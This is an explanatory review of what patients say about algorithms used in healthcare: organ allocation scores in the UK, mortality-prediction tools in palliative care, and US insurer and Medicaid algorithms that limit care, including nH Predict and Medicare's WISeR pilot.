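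Younger patients and those who speak for them do not all want the same remedy. Shona McFadyen, who waited almost four years and was 30 when she spoke to BBC News, said that young people "deserve as much of a chance as older people". Taking age out of the score might satisfy that claim to equal treatment. Walmsley argued that a young person who dies loses more years and has not yet had the chance to live their life. That argument implies that a younger patient should sometimes go first, which would require the service to count survival well beyond five years. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients had done nothing to cause their illness, which is a claim about what people deserve.

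NHS Blood and Transplant has disputed the charge that the score shuts young adults out. Its statement, which Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, said that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and 285 through other routes, which means about 32% of this group's transplants came through the score. These figures refute the claim that nobody so young could get a liver that way. They don't show whether young adults had a fair chance, because they count only those who got a liver and leave out how long they waited.

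Kidney patients gave a different account of what should count, partly because the two studies asked them directly. The table shows how each factor ranked by average rating.

| Factor | UK patients (13 factors) | Australian patients (23 factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue match | 1st | 1st |
| Risk of dying soon, or medical urgency | 2nd | joint 2nd |
| Time on the waiting list | 9th | joint 2nd |
| Quality of life | 8th | 8th |
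| Life expectancy after transplant | 10th | 11th |
| Children or other dependants | 11th | 10th |

Patients in both countries put tissue matching first, and the Australians explained that a laboratory could measure it objectively. They also wanted to spare people the trauma of losing a transplanted kidney, and rarely talked about avoiding waste. Tong and colleagues caution that patients may not have known how much less a close match matters now that anti-rejection drugs have improved. Some of the patients' trust in matching may therefore rest on outdated information.

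The low priority patients gave to life expectancy matters for scores that predict survival. The Australian patients were glad for a transplant to lengthen someone's life, but they thought it wrong to give a kidney to one person over another based on estimated life expectancy, because they did not believe anyone could estimate it accurately. This objection to prediction itself would apply to the UK liver score and the US survival score for kidneys, but much less to a points system based on tissue match and waiting time.

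The two groups seem to disagree about waiting time, though less than the ranks suggest. UK patients rated waiting time 6.6 out of 10 on average, just below quality of life at 6.7. Still, 20 of the 36 named a good match as the most important factor before the interviewer suggested any, and one man on dialysis said that a five-year wait gave nobody a claim to a poorly matched kidney. Almost half of these patients had already had at least one transplant, and Gibbons and colleagues suggest that seeing what a poor match can do may have shaped their view.

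Most liver patients in the UK get no priority for the time they have spent waiting. The British Liver Trust told patients before the review that counting waiting time does not help the service reach the sickest, get the most use from each liver or gain the most life. That is reasonable if the only purpose is to save years of life. But for someone who has spent three years unable to work, the wait is a large part of the harm, and none of those three aims addresses that harm.

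### Disagreement among patients

Patients disagree most sharply about age. Many in the UK study would put a 20-year-old ahead of a 90-year-old, and a 66-year-old woman who had received a kidney said she would have given it up for a young person in the next bed. But eight of the 36 thought nobody should get priority for personal characteristics, including youth, time spent waiting or having children. A woman on dialysis said older people still want to see their grandchildren grow up. Another had been inclined to favour the young until her father died, and then felt he had been entitled to the same chance as anyone else.

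In the Australian groups, most people supported priority for the young in principle and knew that dialysis stunts children's growth. But a few older patients on dialysis admitted that in practice they would not give up a kidney to a younger person who had waited less time, because they might never get another offer. Patients aged 50 or over also gave age more weight than younger patients did, but the ranking showed only how much they thought age should matter, so some may have wanted to protect older people and others to give priority to the young.

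Some patients also favour stricter criteria than organ services use. Many of the Australians were adamant that people who skipped medication or dialysis sessions should not get priority, and some would have kept smokers and heavy drinkers off the list. A few of the same participants said they had given up smoking or unhealthy food only after their own transplant. Two of the UK patients still waiting would have given lower priority to people who misused drugs or alcohol. Tong and colleagues note that organ services leave such judgements out of the ranking to avoid discrimination, although these judgements may affect who gets onto the list. A service that turned patients' preferences into weights would have to decide whether to include preferences like these.

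All the Australian participants did agree that race, gender and religion should have no place in the decision.

### Complaints that the rule is hidden

Sarah Meredith joined the UK liver list in July 2021. She has cystic fibrosis and another inherited disease, alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, and by 2023 she was in constant pain and unable to work. She and her mother had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near a transplant hospital, and she kept her phone off silent in case she got a call offering her a liver. She told BBC News that she was most concerned about her family having to watch her slowly die.

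Narayanan and colleagues describe a patient who discovered the score by accident and found that her own liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. But a web calculator let her see how her age changed the result without following the equations behind it. Narayanan and colleagues take this as evidence that such scores are easier to understand than health services tend to assume, since a patient mainly needs to know how the score behaves in her own case.

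Her mother, Cathy Meredith, recalled her crying in a consultant's office and saying, "I just want to be considered under a fair system." Her daughter also said she did not want preferential treatment, South Hams Today reported.

Her case became public because a newspaper investigated it, but PSC Support's record suggests that the difficulty went beyond her. In 2022 people on the list told the charity they had heard that the scheme disadvantaged patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis. Its chief executive met Douglas Thorburn, chair of the committee that advises NHS Blood and Transplant on liver policy. Afterwards the charity announced in *Liver Transplants for PSC* (2022) that it had "no reason to believe" the reports. The scheme's monitoring committee had raised no concern about the disease, and the pandemic could also explain long waits, since it had lengthened the list for everybody.

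The charity later changed its position. A modelling study in 2024 found that the score favoured older patients, and PSC Support's *Share your view on how livers are offered*, written for the 2025 review, told patients that their long waits could be due to their age. The charity had met the committee's chair and been reassured by the monitoring, but it still had not been able to tell that the patients had a valid concern. Checking waits by diagnosis may not have been enough to expose a problem with age.

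The joint response criticized the score because the weight given to each factor was unclear. Its signatories worried that secrecy would damage patients' trust in their doctors and lead to misinformation about which groups lose out.

Patients may not know a rule even after it is published. Details of the UK kidney scheme, which mostly adds up points, were already online when Gibbons and colleagues interviewed 36 patients, yet few of them could describe it in any detail. Some believed that people moved up the list in order. One woman had heard both that the list had no top and that she was now near the top of it. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the phrase "waiting list" may mislead people and that "waiting pool" would be more accurate.

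Despite this uncertainty, 17 of the 22 patients who gave an opinion on the kidney scheme's fairness called it fair. One man said he knew so little about it that he had to assume somebody had set it up well. Answers like his are better evidence of trust in the health service than of support for the rule. A fifth of the patients wanted more information, and several said they would trust their doctors more if they had it.

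One man who had received a kidney had a "sneaking suspicion" that someone was making moral judgements about who should get one, and he would have been happier to know that the process was "absolutely numerical". Meredith's place, by contrast, was settled by a formula that nobody would explain to her. Neither could check how the decision was made, and a health service could leave patients in that position whether it used a computer or a committee.

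Computation does make the explanation harder, because a liver patient has a different score for every donor and so has no fixed place in the queue for a doctor to report. One way round this is to show patients what they can expect. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* (Zhang, Torkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool for Australian kidney patients and their doctors, who often have to decide whether to accept an imperfect kidney or wait. In the paper's example, a 53-year-old man is offered a kidney from a 67-year-old donor with diabetes. The tool estimates that if he declines, the next offer will come about two months later, and that the next kidney would have an 81% chance of still working after ten years.

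With this tool, the kidney patients in the older studies would have known far more than they did. But Zhang and colleagues built it using data on transplants from before Australia changed its allocation rules in 2020, and they say it still needs formal validation. If the forecast is wrong, a patient might turn down a kidney they should have taken.

### Complaints that nobody can reconsider the result

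Meredith also found that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal. Her mother said consultants had privately told the family that much was wrong with the system but were afraid to speak out. South Hams Today did not name the doctors. In its statement on the review, PSC Support reported that patients facing long waits felt "huge anxiety and frustration" because they could neither understand nor question their priority. It wanted an appeals process open to everyone, and extra points for groups the service identified as disadvantaged, such as its own members.

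A computed score does not explain the lack of an appeal, since the US also ranks liver patients with a formula but allows exception scores and appeals. The hospital makes the request, so a patient still depends on a team willing to apply.

Some patients would be wary of more discretion. A woman in the UK kidney study who had received a transplant sometimes found it unfair when a young parent went without a kidney, but she did not want anybody "playing God" and preferred the existing method because she saw it as more neutral. Appeals bring back the human judgement that she and the man with the sneaking suspicion distrusted. Publishing the reasons for each decision would probably ease his worry more than hers, since he mainly objected to judgements he could not see.

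Patients have also complained that the service listens and then does not act. Walmsley raised the issue of the five-year limit in 2015, ten years before a review recommended a new approach to age. The joint response asked whether the correction for liver cancer patients had worked, and asked the service to publish what patients and the public had told the review. PSC Support complained that adjustments had been left waiting for more than five years. A rule written into software can be harder to change than a doctor's habit. But any adjustment also needs agreement about who should lose. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that favouring one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group".

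Involving patients earlier can help, but it can also delay improvements. Narayanan and colleagues cite the book *Voices in the Code*, which follows the making of a US kidney allocation algorithm. Public participation exposed flaws that the developers had not anticipated and gave the final rule more legitimacy. It also took a decade, during which the transplant network kept using a far worse system to decide who got a kidney.

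## What do people with advanced illness say about algorithms that predict death?

In interviews, seriously ill people have mostly talked about what it would be like to hear a prediction that they will die soon. They have said much less about who should get a clinician's time first. Reaching the top of an organ waiting list is good news, but a patient may be at the top of a hospital's palliative care list because a model predicts that they will die within months, and perhaps nobody has told them that the list exists.

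### How a prediction steers attention

Palliative-care teams can't see everyone who might benefit, and doctors often refer patients late. One way to choose patients is by clinical judgment. At two NHS hospital sites, clinicians asked themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within 12 months. If not, they invited the patient to an optional half-hour conversation about their wishes and hopes, according to *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, a study of the programme. A mortality model instead estimates the probability of death from the medical record. Predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*.

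In a US cancer trial led by C. R. Manz, software estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. According to *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations*, clinicians could then see a list of up to six patients with the highest risk among those due in their clinic the following week. Clinicians' time was the scarce resource, and whether a patient was listed depended partly on who else had an appointment that week. A patient with the seventh-highest risk in a busy week would be left off, but the same risk might put her on the list in a quieter week.

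These prompts change what clinicians do. Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, report that Manz's prompts roughly doubled the odds of a recorded serious-illness conversation among 20,506 patients and cut the odds of treatment with cancer drugs near the end of life by three-quarters. In another trial, with 2,544 hospital patients, a model raised the rate of palliative-care consultations by 44%, and the odds of readmission within 60 days fell by a quarter.

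The fall in drug treatment is as hard to judge as the fall in intensive-care transfers after such conversations, because the counts don't show whether patients chose comfort care or their doctors gave up too soon.

Patients have some say when they can refuse the care they are offered. *Building a presence*, a study of six US health systems, found that three of them used algorithms to identify patients for palliative care. Many of the people identified either declined the service or were found unsuitable when staff read their charts. The number of refusals doesn't show why people declined. Some may have felt too well for palliative care, and others may have taken the offer as a sign that their doctors had given up.

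### Passed over or written off

When a mortality model guides palliative care, someone in severe pain may never get a visit because her predicted risk of death is low, and someone with a high predicted risk may get a conversation about comfort when she still wants treatment.

For *Acceptability to patients and caregivers of a prognostic tool for near-term death*, Ray, Carda-Auten and colleagues interviewed 11 patients with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread beyond the breast, and eight caregivers, all recruited through one clinic in North Carolina. The phone interviews, held between July 2022 and February 2023, were about a tool that would use health records to predict death in the near term. Some participants thought it could signal that a patient needed more end-of-life resources, or help patients choose between further cancer treatment and more supportive care. Others feared that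 patients would take its prediction as a message to "give up", or as a sign that their clinician already had.

That fear has some basis. In earlier research by the same team, cancer clinicians said the tool might help them consider whether to continue treating the cancer. A patient can reasonably want to discuss that question and still worry that her clinicians will decide it from the prediction before she has spoken.

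Most objections in these interviews were to discussing prognosis at all, with or without software, although some people worried that the tool would be wrong. Others were willing to discuss prognosis but had preferences about what they would hear and when. A hospital that starts a conversation whenever a risk score crosses a threshold ignores these wishes unless the clinician first asks whether the patient wants to talk.

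Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, suggest that people with metastatic cancer may fear that a prediction of a poor outcome will lead to less aggressive treatment, whatever they would prefer. This is partly the reviewers' own inference. Only 99 of the 2,114 patients in the 19 studies they reviewed had metastatic disease.

Patients are less likely to complain about being passed over, because those the software never flagged have no reason to know it. Interviews therefore probably understate this problem, and a hospital has to check its records for patients with severe symptoms whom the model missed.

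What a model predicts affects both fears. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for people who build and study these tools, asks developers to link each output to a specific act of care and not to use survival as the only proxy for need. A model that flagged uncontrolled pain could find patients who are suffering but not close to death. The team could also explain the visit by mentioning the pain, which is easier to hear than a prediction of death.

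### Being told a number

Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models*, showed a real report from a survival model to 15 people with metastatic cancer, five family members and ten cancer doctors in one academic health system. The report was for another, anonymous patient and contained a predicted survival curve and a list of the facts that had influenced the prediction.

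Every patient who finished the interview wanted the option of having the model used in their own care. Patients generally said they would trust the results completely if their doctor presented them, but they wanted to know whether the doctor was using a model. Some reacted badly to seeing a median survival time, the point by which half of similar patients would have died. The forecast they saw was for someone else, and their own would probably have upset them more.

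The doctors also saw triage as a possible use. The model would then compare a patient with others and affect how soon she got help. A patient who agrees to hear her own prognosis has not agreed to be ranked by it. The patients' request to know when a doctor is using a model matters more in triage, since a clinician can work through a ranked list without mentioning it.

A more recent study concerns glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour with a median survival of 9 to 16 months even with the fullest treatment. In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in the United States between February and October 2025. The researchers described a model in development at Washington University in St. Louis that uses brain scans and other health data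 to predict how long patients will live and how well they will function. Surgeons could consult it when deciding how to treat the tumour.

All three groups liked the idea that a model could use far more data than a person can, and thought this might help with planning surgery or end-of-life care. They also worried about errors, bias and the model replacing the surgeon's judgement. Twelve of the 13 patients had at least one concern. Eight feared inaccurate predictions, and five gave reasons, some religious, for distrusting the model.

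The interviewers told participants that the model was 90% accurate for life expectancy. If that figure held in practice, the model would be wrong for about one patient in ten, and nobody could know in advance which ones. Some patients and caregivers worried that doctors might deliver the information in a way that confused patients or made them lose hope. A more accurate model would not remove that worry, since a correct prediction can also take away hope.

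These patients may not be typical. All 13 patients and all the caregivers were white, and several people the researchers invited were too sick or too busy to take part. People who would rather not think about their prognosis are also unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about it.

### Why patients want a doctor involved

*A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists* (Rhee, Miller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ethics of palliative care itself. The researchers interviewed 22 people about AI tools in palliative care, a broader subject than mortality prediction. They recruited six patients and four care partners through a single hospital clinic. The other 12 were five clinicians, three bioethicists and four people who were both, selected for their knowledge of such tools and interest in them.

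Participants valued the doctor-patient relationship more than the AI's performance, and they thought people have an intuition and a feel for nuance that software lacks. They agreed that the tools need oversight and wanted new ones to come with patient education. They also thought AI could make care more efficient, extend it to more people and bring a more unified approach to serious illness.

The last theme is the best argument for a mortality model, because a doctor who refers only the patients she happens to think of will miss some. But the first theme implies that a more accurate model would not make up for a worse relationship with the doctor. If a hospital used software to find more patients and then sent a stranger to talk to each of them about dying, it could weaken that relationship, which these participants valued most.

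The themes describe all 22 participants, 12 of whom were professionals, so they are weak evidence of what the six patients cared about most. A patient may be more concerned about whether her own doctor will still be there next month than about the oversight committee a bioethicist might think of first. Rhee and colleagues recommend both committees and patient education, and they want hospitals to use the data only for clinical care. That restriction would presumably stop a hospital from giving an insurer a patient's predicted date of death.

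Heart-failure patients in the north-west of England were more guarded about AI than the American cancer patients. *Patient Perspectives Towards Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure Care* (Suepiantham and Katira, 2025) reports the results of a paper questionnaire given to everyone eligible at one follow-up clinic and completed by 110 people. Only 38.1% were happy for their doctor to use AI in deciding treatment. If the AI and their cardiologist disagreed, 97.3% would trust the cardiologist. About half would be unhappy for AI to create their treatment plan even if it were better than doctors at improving their condition.

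The questionnaire was about treatment and did not mention predicting death. Nearly a third of these patients did not know what AI was, and 93.6% were already confident in their cardiologist's plan. The near-unanimous support for the model in Hildebrand's study may partly reflect who agreed to be interviewed, and that the researchers offered them an option with a doctor still in charge. The survey avoids the first of these problems because no eligible patient declined to take part, although 26 left the form incomplete.

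Clinicians share patients' concern about accuracy, but they also think about their own role. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 US cancer clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months. The clinicians hoped it would lead to earlier conversations and referrals, but were unsure how patients would react. In southern Sweden, Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses about a model that predicts unexpected death within 30 days of an emergency visit. None had used the model yet. The researchers sorted the comments under five standard ethical principles, including justice, and had to add a sixth, "professional governance",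 for comments about professionals' own roles and duties.

### Would software be less prejudiced?

One patient in a European project on Parkinson's disease said that AI would make diagnosis fairer because an algorithm works the same way for everybody: "There is no prejudice." The patient was one of 11 people with the disease who took part in online workshops in 2024, reported in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025). The UK kidney patient who would have preferred an "absolutely numerical" process had a similar hope.

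The remark was about diagnosis, where nobody was competing for a scarce treatment. The same participant also wanted a person to supervise the decision, and thought many people would find it very scary to have a machine decide about their health. A patient can consistently want a rule that ignores who she is when it assesses her and a person who knows her to act on the result.

A rule applied to everyone can still err more often for some people than for others. Obermeyer and colleagues found that US software that chose patients for care-management programmes put Black patients at a disadvantage by predicting cost, even though it left race out. The participant's reasoning would not have caught this problem, because the software applied one formula to everyone. A technical expert in the same workshop cited this software but mistakenly said that it had prioritised patients based on race.

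The panel was unusual in that its members had to speak English well and understand the basics of AI, and came through the contacts of a project member who has Parkinson's. Their average age was 54. Another panel member worried that someone told they had a 75% chance of having Parkinson's might believe their life was over, possibly with fatal consequences.

### Patients who already expect worse care

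Cueva, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, surveyed 72 Black patients in a Seattle county hospital and used interviews with 25 of them. All had an illness with a median life expectancy of two years or less. Three-quarters of those who gave their income had less than $25,000 a year. The questions were about racism, communication and decisions, not algorithms.

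The survey asked patients how far they agreed with 12 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher totals meaning more mistrust. The average total was 36.6. Cueva and colleagues call this high, and it exceeds the averages in some earlier studies of Black patients. But a patient who answered neutrally throughout would score 36, so the average reflects a wide mixture of views rather than uniform hostility to medicine. Patients agreed most strongly with statements about unequal treatment and about staff not taking Black patients' complaints seriously.

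In the interviews, one patient said a doctor had promised to put her back on a transplant list, then told the medical team years later that she was no longer a candidate. Another said that medicine has many ways to help people survive, but "those are not applied to people of color". A third described a brother with a pacemaker who feared somebody might decide to turn off his heart.

Suppose a hospital's software flags one of these patients, and a clinician she has never met comes to ask what she would want if she were dying. Because of how hospitals have treated her, she has reason to suspect that she is about to be offered less treatment. She may be wrong, since patients can receive palliative care alongside treatment. But if she is right, and her doctors treat her less intensively and she dies sooner, her death will seem to confirm the prediction.

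These patients would not necessarily reject a mortality model. Hildebrand's patients trusted the model if their doctor presented it, so someone who doesn't trust the doctor may be less likely to trust the model. But a person who has experienced prejudice from doctors might prefer a fixed rule, as the Parkinson's participant did. Both are guesses until somebody asks these patients. The study cannot show that mistrust explains why Black patients in the United States more often get intensive treatment at the end of life and die in hospital. Cueva and colleagues object to explanations that put the responsibility on patients, and want hospitals to become more trustworthy.

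A hospital can act on some of this without knowing what patients think of algorithms. A clinician the patient already knows can start the conversation, explain why it is happening now, and say clearly which treatments are still available.

### What patients have not been asked

Peerawong and colleagues searched for studies of AI in actual use in adult palliative care and found 15, published between 2021 and 2025. Patients and caregivers were "almost entirely absent" from these studies except as sources of data. None involved patients in designing the tool. Only one relied on interviews or discussion groups, and its three participants were members of a palliative-care team.

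In one of the studies, 40 people with terminal cancer in Taiwan wore smartwatches so that a model could predict death within seven days. The user feedback mentioned in the review was about trouble with charging and mild skin irritation. Researchers could use it to make the watch more comfortable, but not to learn whether anyone wanted the prediction.

The review left out studies of tools that were not yet in use, so its finding doesn't mean that nobody has interviewed patients. The studies by Rhee, Hildebrand, Ray and Parsons together include 45 patients and 31 relatives or other caregivers, and each recruited its patients through one hospital or health system. These people were mostly discussing a tool that had not affected their own care. Little is known about the views of patients whose care a model has already influenced. Peerawong and colleagues recommend interviewing patients and families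 and designing tools with them, though they did not involve patients in their own review.

Claims about what patients want should therefore be narrow. Some people with advanced cancer who are well enough and willing to talk want a prediction to be available and want their own doctor to explain it. Others don't want to discuss prognosis at all. These interviews dealt mainly with prediction in a patient's own treatment, so a hospital could not fairly cite them as support for using predictions of death to ration palliative care.

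Researchers could ask directly whether the only appointment this week should go to a patient in severe pain who has a 10% risk of dying within six months or to a comfortable patient who has a 50% risk. A model that ranks patients by risk of death would rank the comfortable patient first.

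## What happens when an algorithm limits the care that an insurer or public programme pays for?

An insurer or public programme that limits a patient's care has to tell her, usually in a letter saying that it will cut her hours of help or stop paying for a nursing home, whereas a hospital may never tell her that it left her off its palliative-care list. No other patient is visibly waiting for the care she loses, and the payer often justifies its decision by claiming that she doesn't need that care.

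### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays carers to help disabled people with daily tasks such as washing and eating, so that they can live at home. Nurses used to assess each person and judge how many hours of help they needed. The state then kept the assessments but began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups according to how much care similar people tend to use. Each group gets a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the system used about 60 facts about a person, such as weight loss or use of a ventilator.

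People with low incomes and profound physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). An order by a federal judge, D. P. Marshall, names two people whose care the state reduced: Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. The 43% covers only the people who sued, so it doesn't show how hours changed for everyone else in the programme, some of whom may have gained hours.

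Some of the cuts were mistakes. Lecher reported that the software mishandled diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Jacobs needed a lawsuit and an expert witness to learn of the error in her case. During a court hearing, one of the algorithm's designers worked out her group by hand, and the state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation.

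In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the patients' favour. It agreed that they were likely to win, but it did not decide whether a state may let an algorithm set hours of care.

The miscoded formula had left people with too few hours of care. The patients' lawyers write in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the state then moved to a simpler system, which still used algorithms and found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although the lawyers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but it suggests that replacing a complicated formula with a simpler one does not necessarily protect patients, because a strict eligibility rule could leave them with no care.

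### Predicted days in a nursing home

Most Americans eligible for Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over, now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private company runs their plan. These companies often require prior authorization, meaning the doctor must get approval before the patient receives the care. Someone leaving hospital after a fall or stroke may need approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physical therapy.

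The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group has owned since 2020, built nH Predict to manage these stays. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care from the experience of "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17.

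An average like this makes a poor cut-off. Suppose five similar patients stayed 8, 10, 12, 20 and 33 days. Their average is 16.6, but two of the five needed longer, one of them about twice as long. Past stays are also an imperfect measure of need, because they partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. If the database includes people whom insurers sent home too early, their short stays will shorten the predictions for later patients.

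The main dispute is whether anyone could override the prediction. The company says doctors decide. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, called the tool "a guide" for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Potter, a critic of the insurers, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a single stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The target may have applied to an employee's patients on average, but even then it would have given staff a reason to follow the prediction when a patient's own doctor disagreed.

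The Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

The timing suggests a possible connection, but these figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas nH Predict mainly estimates how long a stay should last. One link between the two appears in the notes for a January 2022 presentation, which describe staff completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the tool decided admissions. Even according to the report, the data do not separate the effect of predictive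 technology from that of human reviewers.

### What patients and courts have said about nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Potter writes that Lokken's family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

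After surgery in 2022 to remove a bleeding brain lesion caused by melanoma, Gary Bent could not walk or remember how to read a calendar (CT Mirror, 2024). His doctors wanted intensive rehabilitation, and a place was available, but his plan refused to cover it. His wife, Gloria, could not understand how someone who had "never even seen or met my husband" could overrule the people at his bedside. In *CT Senior Shares Experience Being Denied Care by Medicare Advantage*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, she describes the trauma of "having to fight to keep him receiving the care he needed".

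A naviHealth representative was involved in the decision to refuse Bent care, and reports about the company often mention his case. But UnitedHealth has given the Minnesota court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for intensive rehabilitation, and the court accepted that evidence. Gloria Bent's complaint is about a distant reviewer, who can refuse care without software.

In the Minnesota case, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred several of the claims, but he let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the remaining claims concern whether it kept that promise.

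The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how the company oversaw it. The order also covers records going back to 2017 on the pay and performance reviews of staff who make recommendations about care, but it lets the company keep the source code and underlying data private. These limits suit a contract case, but an outside expert would need the data to learn whether the predictions were accurate or fair to different groups.

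Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action for all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a similar case against Humana, another naviHealth client, to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By July 2026 both sides were asking to change that case's timetable, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Neither court has yet decided whether software replaced doctors' judgement.

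### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, suspects are wasteful or open to fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

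Few of these patients are seriously ill in the sense of having a high risk of death. But a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the records.

A doctor sends the patient's records to a technology company, which uses AI to help review them and approves or refuses the request for coverage. A human clinician must review every refusal. The company earns a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). It loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal.

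Suppose the share were 10% and a procedure cost $10,000. The company would earn $1,000 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. Poor quality scores would make little difference because, according to the records, they cut payments by only 5–10%, or at most $100 here. The prospect of losing an appeal should be a stronger deterrent. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a patient in the pilot can appeal only after having the procedure and submitting the bill. Someone who can't risk paying the bill will go without the procedure, and the company will keep its $1,000.

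Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request was pending for 83 days, although the target was three. By June 2026 CMS had released no comprehensive data, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). Without figures on appeals, nobody outside the agency can tell how many of those refusals were mistaken.

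The rushed start caused much of the early trouble. Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, some of them 23 days old. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the system worked.

Doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a narrowed spinal canal, told BBC Science Focus that he was in pain whenever he was on his feet (*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, 2026). An Ohio doctor wrote to CMS of patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed".

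Most of the accounts in the records come from doctors, who also dislike the paperwork and lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. But a survey of 16 Washington hospitals is consistent with their accounts. Hanson reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. He adds that the letters CMS sent to its contractors do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

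In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of the pilot, but opponents could still use the next spending bill to stop it. The stopgap law that funds the government runs out on 11 December.

### Why winning appeals proves little

The Minnesota lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about nine in ten of the denials that patients challenged were overturned. Critics often cite this as a 90% error rate. But the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the denials that nobody challenged.

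Better figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 requests, that means:

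| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Refused | 120 |
| Refused, then appealed | about 22 |
| Reversed on appeal | about 21 |
| Refused and never appealed | about 98 |

The insurers were wrong in about 17% of refusals if none of the 98 people who did not appeal needed the care, and in about 99% if all of them did. The appeal results cannot narrow this range, because people choose whether to appeal. Those with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the 95% reversal rate too high an estimate for refusals overall. A reversal may also mean only that the doctor sent a missing document.

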